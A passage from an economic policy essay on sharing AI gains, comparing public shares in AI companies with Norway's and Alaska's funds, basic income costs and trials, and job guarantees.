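Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The public would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would have no purchase price to lose. But a fall in the payments would still hurt households that had come to rely on them and states that had promised to use them to pay for schools.

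### Norway and Alaska

Norway's fund held about 21 trillion kroner at the end of 2025, or roughly $2.1 trillion for 5.6 million people. Since 2001 the government has limited its average annual spending from the fund to the expected return after inflation, which it estimated at 4% until 2017 and 3% since. Three per cent of the fund is now around $11,000 per Norwegian, close to the test bill's $12,000. The money covers about a quarter of the government's budget, and citizens receive it as public services rather than cash. An American fund would need about $128 trillion to hold as much per person.

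Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very unlike the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. The oil belonged to the state, and Norway's fund invested the proceeds in thousands of foreign companies so that the country would depend less on oil. A fund that held only AI companies would instead tie public income to one industry. Selling some of the AI shares each year and investing the proceeds across the whole stock market would bring it closer to Norway's model, but the fund would lose some of its shareholder votes in AI companies.

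Even a diversified fund has bad years. Norway's fund lost 23% in 2008 and 14% in 2022, but the government did not have to cut services nearly that much, because the spending limit applies to the average over time.

Alaska started its fund in 1976 with a constitutional amendment that set aside at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. It has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982, when the first payment was $1,000. The 2025 payment was also $1,000, worth less than a third as much after inflation. The fund has grown to over $89 billion, according to the summary of Sanders's bill, or about $120,000 per resident.

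The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in the share of Alaskans with jobs after the dividend began, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before 1982. Spending from the dividend may have created enough local jobs to make up for people who worked less. But $1,000 or $2,000 a year is too little to live on, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a $12,000 payment.

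Alaskans have fought over the dividend since oil revenue fell. The state has no income tax or state sales tax, so it needs the fund's money for schools and police. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, cutting it from around $2,000 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend depends on the legislature's budget every year, even though the law contains a formula for it. A 2018 law limited how much the state may take from the fund but did not say how to divide the money between dividends and public services. The limit soon settled at 5% of the fund's average value over five years. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about $3,900 for 2025, and the legislature approved $1,000. Less than a fifth of what the state takes out now goes to dividends.

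Alaska's constitution protected the fund's capital, which could not be spent without a popular vote, but the payments had no similar protection. This is the strongest practical argument for giving people their own shares instead of holding them in a state fund, because Governor Walker could not have vetoed income from shares that Alaskans owned themselves.

### Votes, board seats and information

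Sanders wants the fund to give the public control over AI companies as well as money. The president would nominate a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm the nominees. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety and another to a representative of labour. No party could hold more than four seats. The commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that harmed the public, and the government would also have seats on company boards.

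A shareholder with exactly half the votes can block a resolution that needs a majority but cannot pass one alone. Some AI developers also have structures that give shareholders little say over the board. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every OpenAI director, according to Fortune (2026). At Anthropic, a trust holds special shares that let it elect a growing number of directors, up to a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The bill requires companies to hand over equity in exact proportion to what is outstanding. If that includes half of every special class, the commission could weaken a trust whose purpose is to put safety before profit.

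Board directors can ask to see information that ordinary shareholders lack, such as the full safety reports that companies publish only in part. They also have to keep company secrets and act in the company's interest, so a public director who learned of a dangerous model could vote against releasing it but might not be free to warn anyone outside the company. A law requiring companies to show regulators the full reports would avoid that restriction.

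A 5% stake gives its owner neither control of a company nor inside information about it. Norway's fund owned a little over 1% of Tesla in 2025 and voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but shareholders approved it with about three quarters of the votes.

| Holding | Power over the company | Inside information | What the public loses if a safety rule cuts the company's value |
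|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of ordinary shares | Almost none | Same as any small shareholder | 5% of the fall |
| 50%, with board seats | Can block decisions | Through its directors | Half the fall |
| Shares in personal accounts | Almost none unless a trustee votes them together | None | Savings, in proportion to the shares |
| Golden share | Veto over listed decisions | Whatever the agreement grants | Nothing |

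A golden share is a share that gives its holder a veto but little or no right to profits. The US government received one in 2025 as a condition of Japan's Nippon Steel buying U.S. Steel. It lets the government stop the company from moving its headquarters or closing certain plants. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block the release of new models without giving the Treasury a financial reason to approve them.

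Large stakes bring a sharper conflict, because the public can lose money when markets react to how it votes. The Nasdaq lost 5.5% on 5 November 2026, partly in reaction to the Democrats' election victory. A $7 trillion fund that fell by the same percentage would have lost $385 billion in a day, or about $1,100 per American.

In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended the guidelines under which the country's sovereign wealth fund drops companies on ethical grounds. It did so after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that following them could force the fund to sell its shares in large American companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Norway had to weigh profit against ethics, but it does not regulate those companies. A government that did regulate the companies it invested in would face the same pressure to put profit first.

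### Shares as protection from regulation

The companies may have self-interested reasons for offering shares. OpenAI's offer became public days after the US government delayed the release of its model GPT-5.6. Axios notes that a stake would give the government a financial interest in such decisions. According to *The State Buys In* (2026), an investor newsletter from Universal Asset Owners, a company with a public stake would be harder to attack and to tax punitively. Zuckerman suspects that the companies also want insurance against Chinese competition and against failing to make a profit.

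That protection would cost owners little. Owners who give away 5% of a company break even if the gift raises its value by 5.3%, and avoiding one strict law could easily be worth more than that. Intel is an uncomfortable precedent. In early August 2025 Trump demanded that its chief executive resign, but about two weeks later, when the deal for the government's stake had been agreed, he was praising the chief executive.

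This objection has good replies. The Treasury already taxes company profits at 21%, which gives it a larger financial interest in profitable companies than a 5% stake would, and Congress still regulates them. Britain earns billions from petrol taxes but has still required carmakers to sell more electric cars. OpenAI's supporters can also argue that refusing the shares would leave all the gains with private investors, who would lobby against regulation anyway.

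Owning part of a few AI companies gives the government a reason to favour them, whereas a corporate tax applies to all companies. A rule that helped newcomers or freely available models would lower the value of the public's shares. If every leading developer contributed 5%, as Altman has proposed, the government would have no reason to favour one of them over another, but it would still have a reason to protect them all from new competitors. That reason would be weaker if the shares were held in a fund that owned the whole market, because the fund would also own the companies that benefit from cheaper AI.

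## Basic income

Cash is the simplest way for a government to distribute money raised from taxes, permits or shares. Some of the loudest support for this comes from people who build AI. According to Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, Elon Musk wrote in April 2026 that a "Universal HIGH INCOME" paid by the federal government was the best response to unemployment caused by AI. Growiec and colleagues note that no country has yet adopted a permanent basic income.

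### What cash can and cannot replace

A basic income would cover people who have never worked, whom unemployment insurance leaves out. It would do less than unemployment insurance for someone who loses a good job and soon finds another. American unemployment benefits average roughly $460 a week, or about $12,000 over the usual maximum of 26 weeks. The test bill's payment would provide $6,000 in that time but would continue afterward, so the basic income compares better the longer someone is out of work.

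A basic income could also serve as the bottom layer of a pension, much like the flat-rate pension that Barr recommends, but the average American retiree would need another source for about half of their current benefit.

A basic income pays everyone the same amount, so it cannot insure people against costs that vary from person to person. A year in an American nursing home can cost more than $100,000, or over eight years of payments.

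In *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026), Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner write that cash gives people security and autonomy but not the standing and routine of a job. They expect this to matter most for the long-term unemployed, a group that would be much larger if AI did most paid work.

### Gross and net cost

The basic income tested here would cost $3.2 trillion before anyone pays tax on it or gives up another benefit. Supporters usually object that this gross figure exaggerates the burden, because many people would fund their own payment through taxes. For example, a 12.5% income tax on three adults with incomes of $20,000, $60,000 and $208,000 would raise $36,000, enough to pay each of them $12,000. The first would gain $9,500, the second would gain $4,500 and the third would lose $14,000, so only $14,000 would be redistributed.

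The objection is fair but has two limits. All three people still face a tax rate that is 12.5 percentage points higher, which determines how much they change their behaviour. The gap between gross and net also shrinks as income becomes more concentrated. If the third person had the whole $288,000 and the others had nothing, $24,000 of the $36,000 would change hands.

The government could also recover some of the money by taxing the payment and cutting benefits that overlap with it. The figures below are rough estimates for today's economy.

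| Step | $ trillion a year |
|---|---|
| Pay $12,000 to 270 million adults | 3.2 |
| Cut each Social Security retirement or survivor's benefit by up to $12,000 | −0.7 |
| End food aid, unemployment insurance, the Earned Income Tax Credit and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled | −0.3 |
| Tax the remaining payments at 17% | −0.4 |
| *Net cost* | *1.8* |

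The net cost is still a third of federal receipts. Much of the saving also comes from people the payment is supposed to help.

| Person | Benefits now | Change with a basic income |
|---|---|---|
| Retiree on the average Social Security benefit | $24,000 | None |
| Disabled adult on full SSI, with $190 a month in food aid | $14,200 | Loses $2,200 |
| Working parent of two on the largest tax credit, with $500 a month in food aid | $13,300 | Loses $1,300 or more |
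| Worker without children who earns $40,000 | $0 | Gains about $10,000 after tax |

The worker on $40,000 gains the most, while the disabled adult and the parent lose. The parent loses because the test bill pays nothing for children. Keeping SSI and food aid would prevent most of these losses and raise the net cost to about $2 trillion.

If AI did most paid work, taxing the basic income would recover almost nothing, because adults with no other income would receive too little to owe federal income tax. Benefit cuts would still save up to $1 trillion. The full saving would reduce the new money the government needed from $3.4–6.3 trillion to $2.4–5.3 trillion, or roughly 8% to 17% of GDP.

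### A payment that keeps pace

A basic income does not narrow income gaps by itself because, as Growiec and colleagues point out, adding the same sum to everyone's income leaves the gaps unchanged. In the first example above, the richest person has $188,000 more than the poorest both before and after the payment. The 12.5% tax cuts the gap to $164,500.

Over time, the rule for raising the payment each year matters more than the starting amount. Suppose that over twenty years the economy grows by 5% a year after inflation, prices rise by 2% a year, the labour share falls from 57% to 20% and the population stays the same. The table shows how the $12,000 payment would change under four rules.

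| The payment rises with | Value after 20 years, in today's prices | Cost, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $8,100 | 2.6 |
| Prices | $12,000 | 3.8 |
| GDP | $31,800 | 10 |
| Capital income | $59,200 | 19 |

Growiec and colleagues want to tie the payment to capital income because a payment linked to prices would fall behind as average output grew. It would still protect people from the same amount of hardship, but it would drop from a tenth of average output per adult to less than a twenty-fifth. Cheap AI could make that less painful by lowering the price of many goods, but it would not lower the price of a house in a crowded city, where recipients would be bidding against people whose incomes had multiplied.

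The choice of rule also determines the taxes a government will need. Jackson and Kanik compare two promises to workers displaced by AI, both funded by a tax on workers whose pay AI raises. Restoring what displaced workers could buy before AI requires a tax rate that rises at first and later falls, because the tax base keeps growing. Giving them an equal share of the gains requires a rate that keeps rising as AI improves.

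### How productive AI would have to be

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable*, calculates how productive AI must become before its profits could fund a payment costing 11% of GDP, which is close to the test bill. The government can pay out this share of GDP:

Θ × (1 − c) × R

R is AI capital's income as a share of GDP. Θ is the fraction of that income the government captures, which Nayebi sets at 14.5%, the effective federal tax rate on corporate profits. Running AI uses up the fraction c, which Nayebi sets at 60% based on outside estimates of OpenAI's costs. R grows with γ, the productivity of AI on tasks that machines can do, where 1 is the level before AI. With Nayebi's figures for the United States, R is roughly 0.14 × γ^1.5.

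The payment becomes affordable when γ reaches about 5.6. If the government captured a third of AI income instead of 14.5%, γ would only need to reach 3.2. Further increases in the share lower the required γ by less and less, so Nayebi concludes that governments can gain a lot from moderate taxation and do not need to nationalise the companies.

The first threshold is impossible to reach. The government receives 14.5% of the 40% that remains after costs, or 5.8 cents of each dollar AI capital earns. To collect 11% of GDP, it would need AI capital to earn 190% of GDP. Even if AI capital earned all of GDP, the government would collect only about half the money it needs. The second threshold is possible, but it requires AI capital to earn 83% of GDP. That would leave 17% for everyone else, less than the 20% labour share in the worst case considered so far.

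The impossible result comes from the way γ enters the model. Machines can do 42% of tasks, and the formula for R multiplies that 42% by γ, so a γ of 5.6 has the same effect as automating 235% of all tasks. It is more common to multiply the machines' output. Because Nayebi assumes that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, better AI would then make the machines' work cheap and reduce their share of income. Nayebi rejects this approach because it would make greater capability count for less, but it may well describe an economy in which some essential tasks still need people, as Growiec and colleagues also expect.

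The 60% deduction, however, is too pessimistic, because AI companies' costs are income for chipmakers and power companies, which also pay tax. Without the deduction, AI capital would have to earn 76% of GDP to cover the payment at today's rates. That is still more than all capital in the United States earns now, so corporate tax at today's rates could not pay for a basic income until AI did most of the work. Nayebi presents the model as a stress test, not a forecast, and its more useful lesson is how much depends on the share the government captures.

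### Effects over generations

The strongest economic case against a basic income concerns its effects on saving and education over decades. In *Universal Basic Income*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024, Daruich and Fernández (2022) simulate an American economy in which parents invest in their children's skills and leave them money. Every adult receives $1,000 a month in 2020 prices, and the government pays for it with a higher tax on wages.

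Adults alive when the payments begin suffer an average loss of well-being equivalent to a 6% cut in consumption. For people born after the economy has settled, the loss is equivalent to a 22% cut. GDP ends up almost 20% lower. People work and save less, and parents invest less in their children's skills because the tax reduces the return on them. Each of these changes shrinks the tax base, so the tax rate has to rise further.

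When Daruich and Fernández instead fund the payment with a consumption tax, every generation gains on average. They attribute these gains to the switch away from taxing wages, not to the basic income. In their simulation of a riskier economy, where more people lose their jobs, adults lose less from the policy than in the main simulation, but later generations lose more.

The model was built for an economy that runs on human work, and its authors say it is not designed to explain automation. Much of the damage comes from discouraging work and education, which would matter less if AI did most paid work. But half of the fall in GDP comes from a smaller capital stock, and that loss could matter more if hardware were the bottleneck. In a variant where the capital stock cannot shrink, adults gain from the basic income. This strengthens the case for funding it with taxes on consumption or rents,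 which discourage saving less than a tax on the normal return does.

### What the trials found

Three trials in rich countries gave randomly chosen people regular payments and compared them with similar people who did not get them.

| | Germany | United States | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 107 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and were not unemployed | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes, in Texas and Illinois | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 |
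| Monthly payment | €1,200 for three years | $1,000 for three years | €560 for two years, instead of benefits |
| Comparison group | 1,580 people | 2,000 people who received $50 a month | People on the same benefits |
| Employment | No change found | 4.1 percentage points lower | No change in days worked in the first year |
| Working time | 1.3 hours a week less | 1 to 2 hours a week less | Not measured in the same way |
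| Well-being | Better, partly lasting after the payments ended | Better in the first year only | Better |

Around 140,000 private donors paid for a German basic income trial, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. The payments raised recipients' household income by between 46% and 110%. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, used employers' reports to the German social security system as well as participants' own answers. About 3% of recipients moved to part-time work, and about 3% more enrolled in training or education. The number of people who left their jobs did not change, nor did the number who found new ones.

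*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports American results that look less favourable, but they do not contradict the German ones. The German sample was too small to rule out an employment effect of up to five percentage points in either direction, a range that includes the American figure. In the American trial, recipients' earnings fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the comparison group, and their partners also worked less. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, although they could afford to search for longer.

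The Finnish trial comes closest to testing whether a basic income could replace existing benefits. According to Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, officials drew the recipients at random from people who were on an unemployment benefit in November 2016. Recipients kept the €560 if they found work, and they did not have to look for it. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022), in *Removing welfare traps*, calculate that this cut the share of full-time pay lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits by 23 percentage points. Recipients still worked no more days than the comparison group in the first year, and they kept using employment services at a high rate even though they no longer had to. Kela's *Basic income experiment* (2020) describes the employment effects across both years as small and reports that recipients felt more secure and mentally healthier.

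People worked somewhat less in two of the trials, but this would add little to the cost of a basic income. In Germany the lost taxes and contributions came to about €90 per recipient a month, or 7.5% of the payment. In the United States each dollar paid out reduced household earnings by about 28 cents, which would cost the government 5 cents at a 17% tax rate. At these rates, the government would lose $150 billion to $240 billion a year on the test bill.

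### What trials cannot show about a world without jobs

Every participant lived in an economy where other people went to work. The German trial excluded unemployed people, and its payments ended after three years, so quitting a good job would have been risky. About 58% of the American participants had jobs, according to the Pathways to Work Evidence Clearinghouse, a US government database. A small drop in working hours shows that most people keep their jobs when they receive some extra money, but it is little evidence of how they would live if no employer wanted them.

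The trials also gave money to too few people to affect prices or wages, and recipients paid no extra tax to fund the payments. If every adult received $12,000, landlords in places with few empty homes could take some of it in higher rent. The American trial did not test the hardest part of replacing benefits. Its organisers excluded people on disability benefits or in subsidised housing so that nobody would lose that support, and Illinois passed a law letting recipients keep food aid and several other benefits.

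The Finnish recipients, who had no jobs at the start, are the closest comparison to people who have lost their jobs to AI. Their improved well-being is encouraging, since the payment was no larger than the benefit it replaced. But they felt better off than other unemployed people in a country where most adults worked, and a basic income might feel quite different in a country where hardly anyone did.

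### Freedom to refuse, or dependence on the payer

Supporters also defend basic income as a source of power. The philosopher Karl Widerquist argues in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013) that people without property are not fully free, because they must work for someone who has it. An unconditional income large enough to live on would give them the power to refuse such work.

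Kasy and Lehner explain how a basic income strengthens workers' bargaining position. Workers who would still receive $1,000 a month if they quit can refuse any job that is worse than living on that money, and can bargain for better terms without leaving. A benefit such as the Earned Income Tax Credit weakens their position because they lose it along with the job. A basic income could also help people organise. The test bill's payment of $231 a week is a little less than half of what the United Auto Workers paid its striking members in 2023, and because it would not come from the union's fund, a company could not wait for it to run out.

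If AI did most paid work, people could still use a basic income to turn down humiliating work, leave a violent partner or spend a year campaigning, but most would have lost the bargaining power they had when their work was needed.

Critics think the payment could leave people weaker. Alex Gourevitch and Lucas Stanczyk argue in *The Basic Income Illusion* (2018) that workers would already need to be very powerful to win a payment large enough to free them from their employers, so the payment cannot be the source of their power. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *Why Universal Basic Income Is a Bad Idea* (2019), compares it to the bread and circuses that Roman rulers used to keep the masses quiet. Erik Brynjolfsson warns in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that if AI replaces people instead of making them more productive, they will have no bargaining power to improve their position and will depend on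 those who control the technology.

The American trial partly tested whether money makes people more active in politics. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* found no effect on political participation, and the results were precise enough to rule out an increase as large as the usual difference in turnout between richer and poorer Americans. Trust in government and support for democracy did not change either. Some evidence suggested that recipients came to see work as more important, including as a condition for public benefits.

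This result is disappointing for Widerquist's supporters, though three years may be too short. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* found that cash transfers had no effect on whether parents voted, but made children from poorer families more likely to vote as adults. Neither study settles whether a basic income would make people more acquiescent. In the American trial, a non-profit organisation gave the money, so no politician could claim credit for it or threaten to take it away.

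### Iran's shrinking payment

Iran has come closer than any other country to a national basic income. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of fuel and bread, which it had long subsidised, and gave people cash in return. Nearly everyone could claim 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, and more than 90% of the population eventually did. The payments came to more than a quarter of the median household's income. Officials had put the first payments into people's bank accounts in advance, but unlocked them only when the higher prices took effect. There was little unrest, whereas petrol rationing had set off riots in 2007.

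The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no general fall in work as a result of Iran's cash payments, apart from some reduction among the young. But the payment stayed at 455,000 rials while prices soared, partly because the programme cost more than the subsidy cuts saved and the government borrowed from the central bank to cover the gap. Without any vote in parliament, inflation cut what the payment could buy to less than half its original level by 2014 and about a fifth by 2019.

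The government could always change the amount of the payment and who received it, and Iranians had little means of defending it in an authoritarian state. Nor did the payment permanently prevent protest. When the government raised petrol prices in November 2019, it promised new payments to about 60 million people, but protests still broke out across the country, and security forces shot hundreds of demonstrators. In 2022 the government introduced larger payments to offset higher food prices and excluded the richest tenth.

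### What a legal guarantee would change

A democracy can also take a payment away. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid into US Social Security for 19 years and retired in 1955. The government deported him the next year because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and stopped his pension under a 1954 law. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension, ruling that workers have no property right to their benefits. Ten years later, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court required officials to hold a hearing before they stop a person's welfare payments. The hearing protects people against arbitrary decisions by officials, but Congress can still cut or end the payments by law.

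Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2010 that human dignity entitles everyone in need to a minimum income, and in 2019 it struck down rules that let job centres cut benefits by 60% or more when claimants refused to cooperate. A similar constitutional guarantee for a basic income could forbid the government to stop anyone's payment over their politics, criminal record or choice of work, and could set the rule for annual increases. Without such a rule, inflation eroded Iran's cash payments, and Alaska's governor was able to cut the state's dividend.

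A guaranteed floor would also make it easier for people to vote for caution about AI. In the example of twenty years' growth, a payment tied to capital income rises by about 8% a year. If a safety rule stopped that growth for a year, each recipient would at first get up to $1,000 a year less than without the pause. A payment tied to prices would not be affected. The government could combine the two, with a constitutional floor of $12,000 that rises with prices and a top-up that rises with capital income. People would then share in the growth, and a safety rule would not reduce the floor they rely on for rent.

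The treasury would still have to fund the floor during a pause. If the money came from taxes on AI companies, the finance minister would have the same reason as before to oppose strict rules. A reserve would reduce that pressure. At 1% of GDP a year, it would take about a decade to save enough for one full year of the test bill, or longer if the government had to draw on the reserve in a recession.

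## Job guarantees

A job guarantee is meant to provide the colleagues, routine and social standing that a basic income cannot. The government would set the wage, and its spending would depend on how many people took the jobs.

### The standard design

The economist Hyman Minsky proposed in the 1960s that the government act as "employer of last resort", mainly as a buffer against recessions. When companies lay people off, some take public jobs and keep earning and spending. When business recovers, companies hire them back by paying more than the public jobs do, and the programme shrinks.

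The Levy Economics Institute, a research centre in New York State, has the most detailed American plan. Its *Public Service Employment* (Wray, Dantas and colleagues, 2018) proposes full-time or part-time jobs at $15 an hour, with health insurance and childcare. The federal government would pay, while local governments and non-profits would propose and run the projects. Companies could not take part, because they might replace their own staff with workers paid by the government. Everyone would earn the same wage whatever their skills, so skilled workers would leave as soon as they found a better job. The $15 wage would also act as a minimum wage, since few people would accept less elsewhere.

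Wray and colleagues simulated ten years of the programme. On their higher estimate, it employed 15.4 million people at its peak. About a third came from outside the labour force, and the rest were unemployed people and part-time workers who wanted more hours. Once running, the programme cost an average of $543 billion a year, and higher tax revenue and lower spending on benefits offset a little over a third of this. Inflation rose by at most 0.74 percentage points.

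The number of people a job guarantee would employ depends on who is eligible and what the job pays. The Hamilton Project (2019) compared American proposals that would employ from several thousand to more than 10 million people. Another proposal, a universal guarantee paying $11.83 an hour, would attract 10.7 million workers, according to Common Dreams (2019).

### The cost at 10%, 30% and 50% of the workforce

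The Levy estimate is easy to scale up, because the cost of one worker is

hourly wage × weekly hours × 52 × 1.45

The factor of 1.45 adds benefits worth 20% of wages and materials worth 25%. At $15 an hour and an average of 32 hours a week, a worker costs $36,192 a year, and 15 million workers cost $543 billion. *After the Wreckage* (Tcherneva, 2026) uses a base wage of $20, roughly equal to $15 in 2018 after inflation. At that wage, a worker earns $33,280 a year and costs $48,256. The table assumes a US workforce of 170 million.

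| Share of the workforce in guaranteed jobs | Workers | Wages paid | Total cost | Cost, % of GDP | Multiple of the test bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 million | $0.6 trillion | $0.8 trillion | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 51 million | $1.7 trillion | $2.5 trillion | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 85 million | $2.8 trillion | $4.1 trillion | 12.8 | 1.3 |

The job guarantee costs less than the test bill until about 39% of the workforce has joined. It pays each worker nearly three times as much as the basic income would. But it pays nothing to pensioners, people too ill to work or parents who stay at home, so the government would still have to fund benefits for them.

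The government would recover little of a job guarantee's cost if AI did most paid work. In the Levy simulation, guarantee workers spend their wages, and private companies hire up to 4.2 million more people to serve them. Companies that ran on AI would instead meet the extra demand with more computing and keep the profit. Taxing the guarantee wages at 17% would recover about $0.5 trillion of the $4.1 trillion cost, but that would be money the government had just paid out.

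Wray and colleagues argue that their programme needs no tax increase, because it puts idle people to work and so raises output along with spending. That is plausible if the programme costs 1% or 2% of GDP, but much less plausible at 13%, when machines owned by others would make most of the goods that guarantee workers buy. The government would have to claim a share of that output through taxes or ownership, as it would to fund a basic income.

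### When the buffer becomes the main employer

All levels of American government employ about 23 million people. A job guarantee employing 17 million would be three quarters of that size, and five times as large as the New Deal's main jobs programme, the Works Progress Administration (WPA), at its peak in 1938. If about 36% of the workforce joined, the government would employ half of all workers.

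A buffer also depends on people being able to return to other jobs. In a recession, an accountant who used to earn $90,000 might accept a guaranteed job at $33,280 for a year. If AI had taken over accounting, she would earn that permanently. She and millions like her would press for higher wages for skilled workers. Wray and colleagues reject such wages because they don't want the program to compete with private employers. That reason would no longer apply once those employers had stopped hiring. But at an average of $35 an hour, guaranteed jobs for half the workforce would cost 22% of GDP.

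Tcherneva, a co-author of the Levy plan, now wants a permanent public employer that rebuilds public services and sets a standard other employers have to match, rather than a programme kept as small as possible. For example, an Uber driver could choose a community transport job with regular hours and full benefits, which would force Uber to offer more. But Uber would have to match the offer only if it still needed drivers. If a self-driving car costs the equivalent of $18 an hour, Uber would keep the driver at a wage floor of $15 but replace him at $20. The guarantee is therefore a better labour policy while AI does some of the work than after it does most of it.

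### India, Argentina and Austria

India ran the world's largest job guarantee. From 2006 it promised every rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year, and about 55 million households took part in the year before the pandemic. The next year, the program took in people who had lost city jobs and returned to their villages, as a job guarantee should, and participation rose to about 75 million households.

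The Indian scheme also supports Tcherneva's point about private employers. When Andhra Pradesh introduced a better system for paying the scheme's workers, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar randomised which areas got it first. They found that the improved scheme raised participating households' earnings by 14%, and that 86% of the gain came from other work, because private employers had to pay more to keep their labourers. A guarantee would lose most of that benefit in an economy where private employers no longer used labourers.

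In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the scheme. The new law promises 125 days instead of 100, but most states have to pay 40% of the cost. States must also suspend the work for up to 60 days a year during sowing and harvest, so that farmers can find workers. Under the old law, spending was supposed to rise with the number of people who asked for work. The central government now decides each state's budget in advance, so the programme can run out of jobs before everyone gets the promised days.

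Argentina came closest to the 10% row of the table. In 2002, after a financial collapse pushed unemployment above 20%, the government offered unemployed heads of households with children 150 pesos a month for at least 20 hours of work a week. The programme, Plan Jefes y Jefas de Hogar, grew within a year to about 2 million people, or 13% of the workforce, and cost around 1% of GDP. The government closed enrolment after a few months, so the programme was never a standing guarantee, and the payment stayed at 150 pesos while prices rose. Emanuela Galasso and Martin Ravallion found that the programme drew as many people from outside the workforce as from unemployment. A government that planned only for the officially unemployed could therefore face twice as many applicants. Argentina later moved many of the women in the programme into cash benefits, although Tcherneva reports that they preferred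 the jobs.

The best evidence on well-being comes from a much smaller trial. Marienthal, an Austrian factory settlement, became famous in the 1930s when sociologists studied how its people lost their sense of time and purpose after the textile mill closed. In October 2020 the public employment service began guaranteeing a job to every resident of the surrounding municipality who had been out of work for a year or more. Taking the job was voluntary. Kasy and Lehner randomly assigned 62 people to start earlier or later and compared the two groups while the second was still waiting.

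Participants who had started the programme reported higher incomes, more security, more social contact, a clearer structure to their day and a stronger sense of being valued. Their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the municipality fell sharply. The organisers budgeted roughly €30,000 a year per participant, which they estimated was about what a year of unemployment costs the state. The results are encouraging, but a trial of 62 people in a town with plenty of jobs cannot show how 85 million people would feel if they all knew that private employers did not need them.

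### What the jobs would be

Proposals for job guarantees usually include work in childcare, care for older people, school support, home insulation and park maintenance. Tcherneva thinks the fear of running out of useful work is mostly theoretical, because programmes abroad found plenty of it. But in those countries, the work would often not have been done at all without human workers. If an AI system with a robot could insulate a house better and faster than a crew of people, sending the crew would take longer and leave the house less well insulated.

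A useful test is whether the recipient would choose a human over a free machine that did the task well. Most patients would want the more accurate reading of their scan, whether a person or a machine produced it. Someone who wants a visitor, a football coach or a fellow singer in a choir usually wants a person. Other jobs, such as jury service, vote counting and policing, may need people because the public would not otherwise accept the result.

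A job guarantee could not occupy half the US workforce just with keeping older people company. At 32 hours a week, those 85 million workers would supply 2.7 billion hours, or about 44 hours a week for each of the roughly 62 million Americans over 65. Few older people would want that much company. With 10% of the workforce, it would be about 9 hours a week each, which many lonely people might welcome. A larger programme would have to include things that people now do unpaid, such as caring for a parent, running a club or making music. A guarantee that paid for those would differ from a basic income mainly in requiring more paperwork.

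### Whether income should depend on work

If the work is worth little, the government could pay people the same money and let them stay at home. Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs consider this alternative in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2024). According to Korinek and Lockwood, the paper finds that making transfers conditional on work is desirable only if work benefits others or has benefits that people fail to take into account.

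An example shows why. Suppose AI has made what a woman produces worthless in the market. Let b be what she gains from the company and routine of a job, and d what she loses in free time. She would work without pay if

b > d

Now let h be the benefits to her that she overlooks, such as better health in ten years, and e the benefits to other people, such as a less lonely neighbourhood. Her work is worth encouraging if

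b + h + e > d

If b is $5,000 a year and d is $9,000, she stays at home. If h is $3,000 and e is $2,000, the total benefit of her working is $10,000, which exceeds the $9,000 cost, so society would gain if she worked. A bonus of $5,000 would be enough to persuade her to take a job. Making her whole income of $33,280 depend on a job would also force her neighbour, who is looking after a sick husband, to take one and lose time worth $30,000. If h and e are both zero, making income depend on a job only takes away choices.

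Korinek and Juelfs argue that as AI lowers the value of labour, the people who produce least and like their jobs least should stop working first. Most welfare systems instead press these people to work. Korinek and Juelfs also suspect that society could eventually find better ways than jobs to provide company and purpose.

The main reply is that a job can benefit people beyond its pay. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found in 1998 that losing a job reduced German men's life satisfaction far more than the lost income could explain. In an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some people cash and others a simple job with the same pay. The job improved mental well-being much more than the cash did.

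This shows that b is large, but not that people overlook it. In the refugee camp, 66% of those with jobs said they would keep working for a time without pay. People who know what a job is worth to them need someone to offer them one, but they don't need the threat of losing their income. The evidence therefore favours a voluntary job guarantee alongside a basic income over requiring people to work for their money.

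Some of the harm of unemployment may also depend on other people having jobs. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became happier when they retired, although their daily lives and incomes barely changed. Once retired, they were no longer expected to work. That expectation might also fade if hardly anyone had a job.

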